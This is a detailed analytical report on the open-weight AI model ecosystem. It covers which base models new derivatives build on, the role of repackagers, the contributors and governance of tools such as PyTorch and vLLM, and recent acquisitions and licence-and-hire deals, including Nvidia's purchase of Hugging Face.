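Lambert and Brand's monthly series groups new derivatives by who developed the base model. In December 2023 Mistral led with 57 percent. Meta overtook it after releasing Llama 3 and peaked at 44 percent in August 2024. Qwen's share began rising with Qwen2.5 in September 2024 and has been at least 40 percent since May 2025. By then, about nine months after its peak, Meta's share had fallen to about 10 percent. In February 2026 Qwen had 69 percent and Meta 11 percent.

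Chinese developers together had 70 percent that month, but those other than Alibaba had only about 1 percent combined. DeepSeek led in downloads of the largest models, yet almost nobody was building on its work. Its models are expensive to run and even more expensive to retrain, and Lambert and Brand describe its usage as concentrated in a few flagship models.

The February shares also fix the HHI within a narrow range. Europe had 4 percent, so American developers other than Meta had about 15 percent:

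Lowest: 0.69² + 0.11² = 0.476 + 0.012 = 0.49

Highest: 0.69² + 0.11² + 0.15² + 0.04² + 0.01² = 0.51

New derivatives of language models are thus about as concentrated as a market with two equal suppliers. Mistral's 57 percent share in December 2023 already put the concentration index above 0.32, so one supplier has dominated for much of the period, though the dominant supplier has changed twice.

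These shares depend on strict filters. Besides applying the download threshold, Lambert and Brand exclude converted copies and any derivative whose parent is not on their list of language models. The last rule leaves out most fine-tunes of fine-tunes, work that starts from a repackager's copy of Qwen, and everything made from image generators, where hobbyists are most active. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs, had the most children of any kind in Laufer and colleagues' data.

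The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports a Stanford analysis in which 63 percent of new fine-tunes in September 2025 were based on Chinese models.

Qwen leads now, but it is less clear whether it will keep that lead. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements and then to more adoption. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) similarly describes derivatives attracting new users, who build more derivatives. Interconnects expects Qwen's lead in downloads to take a year or more to undo.

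Mistral and Meta benefited from the same feedback loop, and each lost the lead within about a year, which is a reason to doubt that Qwen's lead will last. A developer starting a new project can switch to a different parent model by typing a different name. But Qwen has already led for longer than either Mistral or Meta did, and it comes in nearly every size. Its lead probably depends on Alibaba continuing to release good models in all those sizes. Llama and Google's Gemma each kept about a tenth of new derivatives with few new releases, which may be roughly the share a leader keeps after its releases slow.

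### Why counts of Qwen's derivatives range from 100,000 to 300,000

Hugging Face's Summer 2026 report, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. It puts Qwen's total at 2.6 times the total for all Meta models and 4.7 times the total for Llama, which implies about 58,000 derivatives of Meta's models, including about 32,000 of Llama.

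Rai reports that Alibaba's August statement, which claimed 3 billion downloads, also gave Qwen more than 300,000 derivatives. That is about twice the number of models on Hugging Face that list Qwen as their parent. A likely explanation is that Alibaba used a looser definition. According to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, by mid-2025 over 113,000 models used Qwen as a base, while over 200,000 repositories carried a Qwen tag. At the same ratio, about 270,000 repositories would have carried the tag by August 2026, and derivatives on ModelScope could account for the rest. Alibaba may have counted in some other way, but Hugging Face's records support only the lower number as a count of models that list Qwen as their parent.

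| Date | Qwen derivatives | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Over 113,000 | Hugging Face, models with Qwen as a base |
| Mid-2025 | Over 200,000 | Hugging Face, repositories with a Qwen tag |
| March 2026 | Over 100,000 | Luong |
| August 2026 | 151,448 | Hugging Face, Summer report |
| August 2026 | Over 300,000 | Alibaba's statement |
| November 2026 | Over 170,000 | Hugging Face, Fall report, in 凤凰网 |

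The figures for 2026 are consistent. According to the Summer report, Qwen gained 180 to 210 new derivative repositories a day from January to July. At that rate, its total of 151,448 would grow to about 175,000 by the end of November, close to the Fall report's figure. The same rate implies a total of 107,000 to 113,000 at the start of 2026.

The mid-2025 count of 113,000 Qwen derivatives implies that Qwen gained almost none in the following six months, yet it was the base for at least 40 percent of new derivatives in Lambert and Brand's series during that time. Either Hugging Face counted differently in the two reports, or uploaders deleted a great many models in between. Growth rates that combine figures from different reports are therefore unreliable.

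Google does much better in Hugging Face's count of derivatives than in the ATOM Report. Hugging Face counts less than twice as many derivatives for Qwen as for Google, while the ATOM Report counts about seven times as many new ones. Google's total on Hugging Face can include years of work built on BERT and other models that the ATOM Report leaves out. A cumulative total also changes slowly, so a developer can rank high long after people have stopped choosing its models.

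A model's derivative count can overstate the number of serious projects built on it. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* names Qwen1.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model from early 2024, as the Qwen model with the most derivatives. Hugging Face says small models are popular because they are easy to run and fine-tune, which makes them practical for companies with little computing power. A model that small would also suit a student's first exercise or a script for mass uploads.

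### The repackagers

Between August 2024 and August 2025, three repackagers had 24.4 percent of downloads of new models in Longpre and colleagues' data, though the paper gives the total as "over 22%". The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4 percent. It supplies files for LM Studio, a desktop program for running language models at home. Comfy, with 5.4 percent, does the same for ComfyUI, a program for generating images. Mlx-community, with 2.6 percent, converts models for Apple's chips.

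Quantized and repackaged copies became more common as models grew. The average downloaded model had 827 million parameters in 2023 and 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. The largest releases are too big for most users' computers, and quantization helps by reducing the memory a model needs. Among popular models that researchers labelled by hand, quantized ones rose from 1.1 percent of downloads in 2023 to 12.2 percent in 2025. Judging by their names, at least five of the ten most downloaded new models of 2024–25 were converted or repackaged files.

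The volunteers and small companies that repackage models decide much of what people can run at home, because they choose which models to convert and how soon. Most people who use these desktop programs cannot run a model that exists only in its developer's original format. Few of the ten largest model families have official GGUF files, according to 华尔街见闻. Qwen's GGUF files nevertheless get about 39.6 million downloads a month, nearly twice as many as Gemma's and more than five times as many as Llama's.

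Repackagers also choose the precision of the weights. A 4-bit copy may give worse answers than a 16-bit one, and a user who downloads the default file may never compare the two. The warnings and licence terms on the original page reach the user only if the repackager copies them. If the developer corrects the model, users of the copy must wait for a new conversion.

Repackaged copies of even the largest open-weight models are now available. By July 2026 the hub had GGUF versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with about 284 billion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi-K3, with about 2.8 trillion. Enthusiasts can run such models by linking several consumer machines. Repackagers are lowering the cost of the hardware needed to run a frontier model, though that cost still limits who can misuse one.

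Unsloth mostly repackages other developers' models. It publishes quantized copies and versions prepared for fine-tuning, which people use as starting points for their own models. Hugging Face ranks it third as a source of derivatives, behind Qwen and Google. If the ranking uses one measure throughout, Unsloth has more recorded derivatives than Llama's developer, Meta, which had about 58,000.

Many models listed as descendants of Unsloth's are really descended from Qwen's, as the Summer report notes. A developer who fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model will usually name Unsloth as the parent, so a count of direct parents credits Unsloth instead of Qwen. Repackaging also matters for security, because the parent tag records only what an uploader claims about a file. Someone could alter the weights and still label the result a plain conversion.

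### American models on Chinese bases

Chinese labs used to be the ones that depended on American models. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes how many of them first built on Llama and its architecture after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Chinese company's fine-tune of an American model, was still among the ten most downloaded models of its size in May 2026.

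In the first seven months of 2026, most American open releases above 100 billion parameters were fine-tuned, quantized, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese models, according to Hugging Face's Summer report as 华尔街见闻 summarises it. The original American models at that scale came mainly from Nvidia (the Nemotron 3 series) and the start-ups Thinking Machines Lab (Inkling) and Arcee AI (Trinity-Large). In five of the seven months, the largest original American release had fewer than 130 billion parameters. The largest Chinese release each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion.

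The phrase "most American releases" sounds more significant than it is. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD each published over 200 new repositories in 2026, more than any other company, and many of these files adapt a model to run well on the company's own processors. AMD uploaded many conversions of very large models but no original model of that size. A Chinese model converted for an AMD chip is closer to a demonstration of the chip than to an American AI product. The statistic is strong evidence that few American companies train open models of this size, but weaker evidence about how many American products depend on Chinese ones.

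Part of the appeal of Chinese models is their permissive licences. Of the 178 Chinese models above 20 billion parameters released in those months, 59 percent had an Apache 2.0 licence and 22 percent an MIT licence. Both let a company modify a model and sell the result. Only 29 percent of American models of that size had either licence, and another 30 percent stated no licence.

American companies have begun to respond. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, and Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning a day later. Both have about 30 billion parameters, so far more people can fine-tune them than can fine-tune a trillion-parameter model. Neither release has visibly slowed Qwen, whose number of derivatives was still growing in November at about the same pace as in the summer.

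### Many modifiers, few starting points

Laufer and colleagues' data also make it possible to measure how concentrated the starting points are across the whole hub, including image and speech models. The paper counts 119,795,843 pairs of siblings, meaning pairs of fine-tunes with the same parent. A parent with k fine-tunes contributes k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the sum of the squares of all the k's is twice the number of pairs plus the number of fine-tunes:

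Sum of squares = 2 × 119,795,843 + 191,072 = 239,782,758

Dividing by the square of the number of fine-tunes gives the HHI among parent models:

HHI = 239,782,758 / 191,072² = 0.0066

The inverse is about 152, so fine-tuning on the hub is as concentrated as if 152 of the 1.86 million models people could have chosen shared the 191,072 fine-tunes equally.

By the thresholds that competition authorities use, 0.0066 is a very low concentration score. But it counts every size and version of Qwen or Llama as a separate competitor, and it mixes language models with image classifiers and speech recognisers. Adding up each developer's models would raise it considerably. Lambert and Brand count by developer and look only at language models, and they find concentration equivalent to a market with two equal-sized suppliers.

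The modifiers are harder to count, because the trees list repositories rather than people, and one account can publish hundreds. But Qwen alone gains about 200 derivative repositories a day, and individual users account for more downloads of popular models than companies do. A safety requirement on everyone who modifies models would apply to thousands of people, many of whom publish under a username, while a requirement on base-model developers would apply to a few companies.

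## What code contribution records show about the tools

The people who fine-tune, merge and convert open-weight models mostly use the same few open-source programs. GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code, holds a public log of every change to these programs. Thousands of people have contributed to each of the largest tools, but a handful of employers pay for much of the sustained work. At vLLM, the most widely used inference engine, 61 people can approve a change.

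### What each tool does

PyTorch is a framework for building, training and running neural networks. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) cites a count in which almost 70 percent of machine-learning papers with published code use it. Hugging Face's Transformers library works at a higher level. It contains code for many model architectures, so users can download a model from the hub and fine-tune it with a few lines of code.

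Inference engines run a model once it is ready. vLLM and SGLang serve a model to many users at once in a data centre. vLLM splits the memory for each conversation's intermediate results into small blocks, as an operating system does with a computer's memory. According to Ant Open Source's *The Community Stories of vLLM and SGLang* (2025), this let it process up to 30 times as much text as a server built on Transformers. SGLang also reuses those results when several requests begin with the same text. Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp in 2023 to run models on ordinary computers.

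| Tool | Job | What would stop without it |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Builds, trains and runs models | Most new training, and vLLM, which reaches most chips through PyTorch |
| Transformers | Defines architectures and loads models | The usual way to load and fine-tune models from the hub |
| vLLM and SGLang | Serve large models to many users | Efficient hosting of large models |
| llama.cpp | Runs models on ordinary computers | Home use of the GGUF copies that repackagers publish |

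If a project's developers stopped working on it, installed copies would keep working. Problems would start with the next models and chips, because each new architecture and type of processor needs new code. vLLM supports over 1,000 model architectures and 600 types of accelerator. Users could replace vLLM with SGLang, which now has most of the same features. PyTorch would be harder to replace because other tools build on it and because its main rival, Google's TensorFlow, has lost most of its users in this field.

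An update to one tool can also break another. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) describes tests that passed on a Monday and crashed that Wednesday because another library, such as Transformers, had released a new version in between. The vLLM team now specifies the exact version of every library it tests with.

### How researchers match code to people and employers

Contributor studies start from commits, which are saved sets of changes to the code, each recorded with its author's name, email address and the date. To identify the employers behind commits to PyTorch, Yue and Nagle first read the employer each contributor had entered in their GitHub profile. They then checked the domain of the email address, so that an address ending in nvidia.com pointed to Nvidia. For anyone with more than 100 commits, they also looked up the person's GitHub and LinkedIn pages by hand.

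The main weakness of this method is that private email addresses can hide a contributor's employer. Of the 4,138 people who contributed to PyTorch between April 2020 and September 2023, 2,022 had no identifiable affiliation, and some of them probably worked for a company. Yue and Nagle also counted anyone whom any source had ever linked to Meta as a Meta employee, which would overstate the number of Meta contributors. These errors affect counts of people more than counts of commits, because most unaffiliated contributors made only one commit.

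Another common measure is the smallest number of people who together made half of a project's commits. Developers call it the bus factor, after the number of people a project could lose to a bus before it stalled, but the term has no fixed definition. In October 2026, the Linux Foundation's *vLLM* page listed the bus factor as 952 active maintainers with the right to merge code. That figure covers every repository under the vLLM name, while vLLM's own list for the main project has 61 people.

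Some researchers prefer a collaboration score such as OpenRank, which a laboratory at East China Normal University developed. It treats GitHub as a network in which developers link the projects they work on. A project scores higher when many active developers work on it, much as a search engine ranks a page by the pages that link to it. OpenRank therefore gives less weight to many tiny commits from one person. It still measures activity, so a widely used library that no longer needs changes can score low.

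Bots distort all these measures by constantly updating version numbers and fixing formatting. Researchers usually remove accounts with names such as "dependabot", but this misses bots with ordinary names. A commit can also be anything from a corrected typo to a month's work. AI coding tools make commit counts even less reliable, because one person can now submit far more code. vLLM's rules require contributors to disclose AI help and forbid submissions that no human has reviewed.

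### PyTorch before and after the foundation

*Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) examines TensorFlow, Transformers and PyTorch while each was hosted by a single company. It covers PyTorch up to September 2022, when Meta's ownership ended. It draws on commits matched to companies, a map of which companies worked on the same files, and interviews with ten developers. In all three projects, the host company wrote about 80 percent of the commits and outside companies wrote about 20 percent. The host could also make decisions alone, such as changing the licence.

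In Yue and Nagle's figures, which run to 2024, Meta made 71 percent of all PyTorch commits, other companies made 18 percent, and people without a known employer made 11 percent. Without that last group, Meta's share is 80 percent (88,001 of 110,222 commits), the same as the earlier result. PyTorch's bus factor is one when counted by employer.

In September 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to a new PyTorch Foundation within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) named AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia as members of the new foundation's governing board. The board handles business matters, and *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how PyTorch kept its technical leadership.

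Yue and Nagle used Meta's handover of PyTorch to test whether outside companies contribute more when no single company is in control. The code was free to use both before and after, so only control had changed. They compared employees of outside companies with unaffiliated contributors over the same months and found that the outside employees became about 25 percent more likely to contribute. Meta's participation rose during the preparations and dropped sharply after the announcement.

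Nearly all of the increase in outside contributions came from chip makers. A chip maker has to write code that makes PyTorch run on its own processors, and Meta could have dropped support for that code after the chip maker had paid for the work. Once the foundation had reduced that risk, chip makers invested more. Cloud providers and application companies did not change their behaviour. A company that builds an application on PyTorch can keep using the code whatever the project's leaders decide.

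The 25 percent figure is somewhat uncertain. The estimate for the months after the announcement is about as large as the one for the preparation period, but it is noisier and not statistically significant. Nagle's laboratory also receives money from the Linux Foundation, which had no role in the analysis. The contrast between chip makers and other companies is stronger evidence, because Yue and Nagle found it again when they used TensorFlow contributors as a comparison group. TensorFlow had no change of control.

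The foundation did not end Meta's lead in writing the code. In July 2024, PyTorch's public code still mirrored a version inside Meta, so only Meta employees could complete a merge. In mid-2025, Ant Open Source's *Open Source LLM Development 2025* (2025) found that the top contributors were all identifiable as Meta staff. Over 9,000 pull requests (proposed changes), or 9 percent of the total, were labeled as exports from Meta's internal code. Similarly, Osborne and colleagues cite research showing that IBM continued to dominate the older Eclipse programming tools long after it had set up a foundation for them.

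Records from 2026 show that PyTorch is a busy project, but not who pays for it. The PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI* counts 4,415 commits in the second quarter, with no breakdown by employer. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation* page listed 39,981 contributors from 5,666 organisations in April. That number must include people who reported faults or joined discussions, because ecosyste.ms' *pytorch* page lists only 4,651 people who committed code. Of those, 3.8 percent used academic email addresses.

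Large companies also supply the machines used to test PyTorch. Every change has to pass tests on many kinds of hardware, and the PyTorch Foundation says it could not sustain this testing without its members and partners. It names Meta, Amazon Web Services, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia as critical. If Meta withdrew, the other companies could keep PyTorch running, but they would have to replace most of the people who write it.

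### Who maintains vLLM and SGLang

vLLM began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. When it adopted open governance a year later, vLLM (2024) named Berkeley, Amazon, IBM, Databricks, Snowflake and several start-ups among the groups maintaining it. By the end of 2024, vLLM (2025) had more than 15 full-time contributors from at least six organisations. The project joined the PyTorch Foundation in May 2025, as a gift from Berkeley. The foundation now hosts six projects, including the training library DeepSpeed and Safetensors, a file format for weights. SGLang, llama.cpp and Transformers are not among them.

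The number of vLLM contributors depends heavily on who counts as one. The Linux Foundation listed 24,680 in April 2026. That month, Smith, a vLLM maintainer at the software company Red Hat, put the number at over 2,000, from more than 50 major companies, in *Project Update*. Figures from Ant Open Source explain much of the gap. By August 2025, over 10,000 people had joined vLLM's discussions, and nearly 2,000 had submitted code. A single release in May 2026 contained 459 commits from 230 people, 63 of them new contributors, according to the release notes on SourceForge (2026).

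Far fewer people can approve changes to the code than contribute them. vLLM's *Committers* page listed 61 active and 18 former committers in late November 2026. One committer's approval is normally enough to merge a change. vLLM's *Governance Process* lists twelve project leads, who set the roadmap. Five of them are also lead maintainers, who settle disputes and can merge trivial or urgent changes directly.

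The best current evidence on contributors' employers is a list of 60 people whom Luu thanked in July 2026 for work on vLLM's testing system. Luu works at Inferact, a start-up founded by vLLM's creators. The table compares the 60 people with the twelve project leads. Information on the leads' employers comes from Luu's list and *Inferact (vLLM)*, a page by the investor Redpoint that names the founders.

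| Employer | People thanked for testing work | Project leads |
|---|---|---|
| Red Hat | 15 | 3 |
| Inferact | 7 | 5 |
| Meta | 7 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 7 | None identified |
| Google | 6 | None identified |
| Other employers, independent or not known | 18 | 3 |

Red Hat employs 25 percent of the 60 people on the list, and the top four employers together account for 60 percent. The HHI is about 0.13, roughly what eight equal-sized employers would produce and far lower than the figure for PyTorch's commits. The list covers only one part of the project, and it counts someone who fixed one test the same as someone who worked on testing full time. It probably gives too much weight to chip makers, who lend hardware for the tests.

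Control of the project is more concentrated than the work on it. Inferact and Red Hat employ eight of the twelve project leads. Three of the five lead maintainers (Woosuk Kwon, Simon Mo and Kaichao You) are founders of Inferact, so one start-up has a majority in the group that settles disputes. Meta's only identified lead, Charlotte Qi, is already listed as a former committer.

vLLM's rules try to keep companies from buying influence. Committer status belongs to individuals, who keep it when they change jobs, and nobody can pay for it. In its launch statement, which StorageNewsletter (2026) published, Inferact promised that vLLM would remain open. These rules protect the project from a hostile sponsor. They do less about a company that already employs the leads, whose working hours it controls.

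Some parts of vLLM depend on one person. The project's list of owners covers 48 areas of the main engine. Eleven areas, including security, have a single owner, and one, the link to the computing framework Ray, has none. Other committers can step in, and the project says they help one another across areas, but someone new to the security code would need time to learn it. An attacker who took over a committer's account could also reach many servers.

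Anyone can copy open-source code for free and continue developing it elsewhere, but testing it is expensive. vLLM merged 1,918 commits in June 2026, and its tests used 13 million minutes of machine time, about 113 hours per commit. Partner companies lend much of the hardware, a fleet worth millions of dollars a year.

Even that testing misses faults. In May 2026, vLLM needed two emergency patches within days of a release because gpt-oss failed on some of Nvidia's newest chips and DeepSeek V4 ran very slowly on others. A group that split off from vLLM would have to find its own test machines or support fewer chips.

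SGLang is smaller than vLLM. Ant Open Source found that 194 developers had written code for both engines by August 2025. They made up about 30 percent of SGLang's code contributors, which implies a total of roughly 650. SGLang's core contributors came from Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese company Skywork, Oracle and LinkedIn, while Red Hat was central to vLLM's development. About 52 percent of SGLang's contributors were based in China, compared with 33 percent of vLLM's.

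The two engines' contributors therefore have different leading employers, and losing one sponsor would probably not stop both projects. But the projects share some skilled contributors, and a company that hired a few dozen of them could slow both at once.

### Maps of the wider toolset

Ant Open Source, the open-source team of the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, has twice mapped the tools for building with language models. For the May 2025 edition, it started from well-known projects such as PyTorch and vLLM, followed their developers to other projects, and kept the 135 projects with an average monthly OpenRank above 10. PyTorch led the training frameworks, and vLLM had the largest gain in OpenRank of any project.

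Ant Open Source's *Open Source LLM Development Landscape 2.0* (2025) uses data from August 2025 and lists 114 projects, fewer than the first edition. Ant had raised the minimum score to 50 and begun selecting from GitHub's global ranking, so the shorter list is not evidence that the field shrank. The new edition added 39 projects and dropped 60, most of them because they fell below the new minimum. The top ten includes PyTorch, vLLM, SGLang and Ray, along with application-building tools such as Dify and n8n. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding tool that was not in the first edition, came third.

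The turnover was fastest among applications. Ant reports that Hugging Face gradually abandoned its inference engine, Text Generation Inference, which had fallen behind vLLM and SGLang. So a company can give up a tool without much harm when a better one exists. The change also left two engines doing work that three used to share.

Developers in the United States made 37.4 percent of contributions to the mapped projects, and developers in China made 18.7 percent. In model downloads, China is ahead of the United States. The contribution shares are rough because Ant could identify a location for only about a third of the 366,521 developers.

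Ant has a stake in the field it maps, which includes its own projects, such as DB-GPT, a framework for working with databases. It also uses the maps to guide Ant Group's choices of technology. Staff of the laboratory that developed OpenRank co-wrote the first edition. These ties are unlikely to have distorted the ranking of PyTorch and vLLM, which matches other records, but the choice of smaller projects to feature deserves more caution.

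### Agent frameworks and open model projects

A framework for AI agents is a library for building programs in which language models plan steps, use other software and pass work to one another. In *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026) followed 15 of these frameworks on GitHub from late 2022 to March 2026. After removing accounts with bot-like names, they counted 12,594 people who had written code. Three of the four authors work at Cisco.

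LangChain, the oldest of the 15 frameworks studied, had 5,362 contributors, or 43 percent of the study's total. Only 590 people had contributed to frameworks from more than one organisation, and 82.5 percent of them had worked on LangChain. Other frameworks build on it or connect to it, so it is shared infrastructure, like PyTorch. The sample probably overstates how stable the frameworks are, because Zhang and colleagues chose ones that were still prominent in 2026.

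The study also shows why a project's popularity is a poor guide to who does the work. GitHub users can show interest in a project by giving it a star, and AutoGPT received 111,967 stars in April 2023 alone. It has about 9 contributors per 1,000 stars, compared with 41 for LangChain. Almost 28 percent of the stars for another framework, Langflow, came from accounts with suspicious features, such as being a few days old with an empty profile.

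Microsoft's frameworks kept the largest share of their early contributors. About 69 percent of those who joined Agent Framework in its first six months contributed again, but 58 percent of that group showed signs of working for Microsoft. LangChain kept about 45 percent of its early contributors, and almost none of them worked for the company behind it. A high return rate can therefore mean that one employer is paying people to keep contributing, and such a project could lose many of its contributors quickly if the employer changed its plans.

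These records don't show why tools attract thousands of contributors while so few organisations train base models. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025). The projects came from four continents and were run by organisations ranging from volunteer groups to large technology companies.

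Interviewees described collaboration on six kinds of work: models, data, software, evaluation, computing power and community. How far outsiders can join depends on the expertise a task needs, whether people can divide it into parts, and who controls it. Software is easy to divide, since a chip maker can add support for its processor without changing the rest of the code. Training a model is harder to share. Project teams mostly choose their partners during the early stages, and wide participation starts after the release.

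Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common each arrangement is, and the developers interviewed came from projects that were already unusually open. One exception to the pattern is the language model BLOOM, which more than 1,000 people from 250 organisations worked on together before its release, although they trained it on a supercomputer that the French government subsidised.

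## What case reports show about acquisitions and hiring

A company that employs most of a project's maintainers, as Meta did at PyTorch, decides much of what happens to the project. A company can quickly gain that control by hiring the maintainers or buying their employer. Between December 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic, Hugging Face, OpenAI and Nvidia each announced such a deal for a team behind widely used open software. Most public knowledge of these deals comes from announcements and news reports, which cover terms and promises well but contain little about results.

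### Purchases, acqui-hires and licence-and-hire deals

In a purchase, the buyer takes over the whole company, including its code, contracts and staff. An acqui-hire is a deal in which the buyer mainly wants the staff. In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer pays for a licence to the start-up's technology and offers jobs to the people who built it, but doesn't buy the company, which carries on with its remaining staff. Siegel Singh (2026), in *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don’t Exit*, calls this a "reverse-acquihire" and dates the trend to 2024.

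A company can avoid merger review by licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its engineers instead of buying the start-up. American law requires companies to report large purchases of shares or assets before completing them, but engineers need no regulator's approval to change jobs. A non-exclusive licence leaves the start-up owning its technology and free to license it to others, though it may still lose the people who made it a competitor.

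Poolside, which makes open-weight models for writing code, is the clearest example in this field. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay Poolside $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to its model-building software. Nvidia is also offering jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff and investing $1 billion in the remaining company, where the three founders are staying.

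Poolside told its investors that its deal with Nvidia was neither an acquisition nor an acqui-hire. It is not an acquisition, since Nvidia does not take over the company. The claim that it is not an acqui-hire is harder to accept, because the licence fee works out at $55 million for each person Nvidia wants to hire. 권 (2026) reports in *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수* that these engineers will work on Nvidia's Nemotron models.

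Nvidia had already made similar deals with two hardware start-ups, Enfabrica (about $900 million) and Groq ($20 billion). Groq stayed independent, and by August 2026 investors valued what remained of it at $3.5 billion. The US Federal Trade Commission has announced an investigation into licence-and-hire deals, and the Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia designed the Groq deal to avoid a merger review, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

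### Three teams that maintain open-source tools

Three deals moved the maintainers of popular open-source tools to AI companies.

| | llama.cpp | Astral | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| New employer | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Announced | February 2026 | March 2026 | December 2025 |
| What the employer obtained | The founding team and influence over the tool's direction | The company, its engineers and the Python tools uv, Ruff and ty | The company and its JavaScript toolkit |
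| Licence | MIT, unchanged | Permissive, unchanged | MIT, unchanged |
| Maintainers before | Georgi Gerganov's ggml.ai, with outside contributors and some Hugging Face staff | Staff of a start-up with venture funding | Staff of a start-up with venture funding |
| Maintainers after | The same team, full-time | The same team, in the group that makes OpenAI's coding agent Codex | The same team |
| What has changed since | Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face | Neither company's announcement mentioned pyx, Astral's commercial product | Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs faster |

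Only llama.cpp is central to open-weight models, because home use of GGUF copies depends on it. Bun runs JavaScript programs, and uv installs the libraries a Python program needs. Developers of open-weight models may use both, as other programmers do, but the models run without them.

In *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, software developer Willison (2026) explains that Gerganov's program mattered from the start because it let people run Meta's original LLaMA on a MacBook. The model had previously needed Nvidia hardware and CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Willison is optimistic about ggml.ai joining Hugging Face because the company has looked after its Transformers library well.

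Hugging Face promises in *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* that Gerganov's team will keep full control of technical decisions and spend all its time on the project. It also plans one-click use of llama.cpp with Transformers and easier installation for casual users. But Hugging Face gains direct influence over llama.cpp's roadmap, as SitePoint's *GGML joins Hugging Face* points out.

Bun's founders sold to Anthropic because they did not want to build a business around the tool. They had raised $26 million and had no revenue, but had enough money for four years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic brings Bun in house*. Anthropic already depended on Bun, because it ships Claude Code to millions of users as a Bun program. Bun told its users that this gives Anthropic a direct incentive to keep the tool excellent, and Anthropic has promised to keep it open source and keep investing in it. The incentive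 is real, but it covers only the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses.

Astral's sale caused more alarm. Programmers downloaded its tool uv more than 126 million times in the month before the announcement, and some had worried for years about a venture-funded company owning something so basic. OpenAI (2026) says it plans to support Astral's open-source products once regulators approve the deal, and to connect them more closely with Codex.

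Willison's main concern in *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty* (2026) is that a deal for both a product and its engineers can later become a deal for the engineers alone. Willison raises the further possibility that OpenAI could use its ownership of uv against Anthropic, whose coding agent competes with Codex. Willison also describes a different arrangement, in which OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of the agent program OpenClaw, but is moving the project to a foundation, so his employer will not own it.

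None of these companies has published a count of releases or outside contributions before and after its deal. Willison says that Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, has significantly improved Claude Code's performance, but that benefits the buyer's product and is little evidence of how the deal has affected Bun's other users.

Anyone could make the count from GitHub's public logs. But AI coding tools inflate commit counts, so a before-and-after comparison would be misleading on its own. The count should also be compared with that of a similar project that kept its owner, as Yue and Nagle used TensorFlow to check their results on PyTorch.

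### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion less than seven months after Hugging Face hired the llama.cpp team. About $1 billion of that is equity to keep staff, according to Hale (2026), in *'The planets aligned'*. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The llama.cpp team, whose software lets people run models locally without Nvidia hardware, would then work for Nvidia, along with the maintainers of Transformers and the staff who run the hub.

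In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promises that the hub will stay open to models from every developer and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. He also says that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, approached Nvidia. According to *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026), Delangue had earlier turned down $500 million from Nvidia and warned about concentrated power.

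Nvidia has good commercial reasons to keep the promise. Free models create demand for chips, and closing the hub to rivals would drive away the developers who make it valuable. A subtler risk is that new features could work first or best on Nvidia's processors without breaking any of Huang's commitments.

The Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use the hub to hurt rivals. Reuters first reported the questions, and CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). 华尔街见闻 reports that the department is also reviewing Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. Nvidia promised to keep access to that software open too. An inquiry is not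 evidence of wrongdoing, and such inquiries often last years.

The Next Web (2026) argues that the hub's most valuable asset is that it belongs to nobody. Neutrality also mattered to customers of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. After Meta made a licence-and-hire deal with Scale in 2025, OpenAI and Google, which had been Scale's largest customer, ended their contracts, according to Siegel Singh. They feared that Meta would learn about their work.

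Hugging Face is less exposed because most of what it hosts is public, though companies that store private models there have more reason to worry. AMD and other rival chip makers may also hesitate to help improve llama.cpp. Yue and Nagle found that outside chip makers contributed more to PyTorch after Meta gave up control, and contributions could fall when a chip maker takes control.

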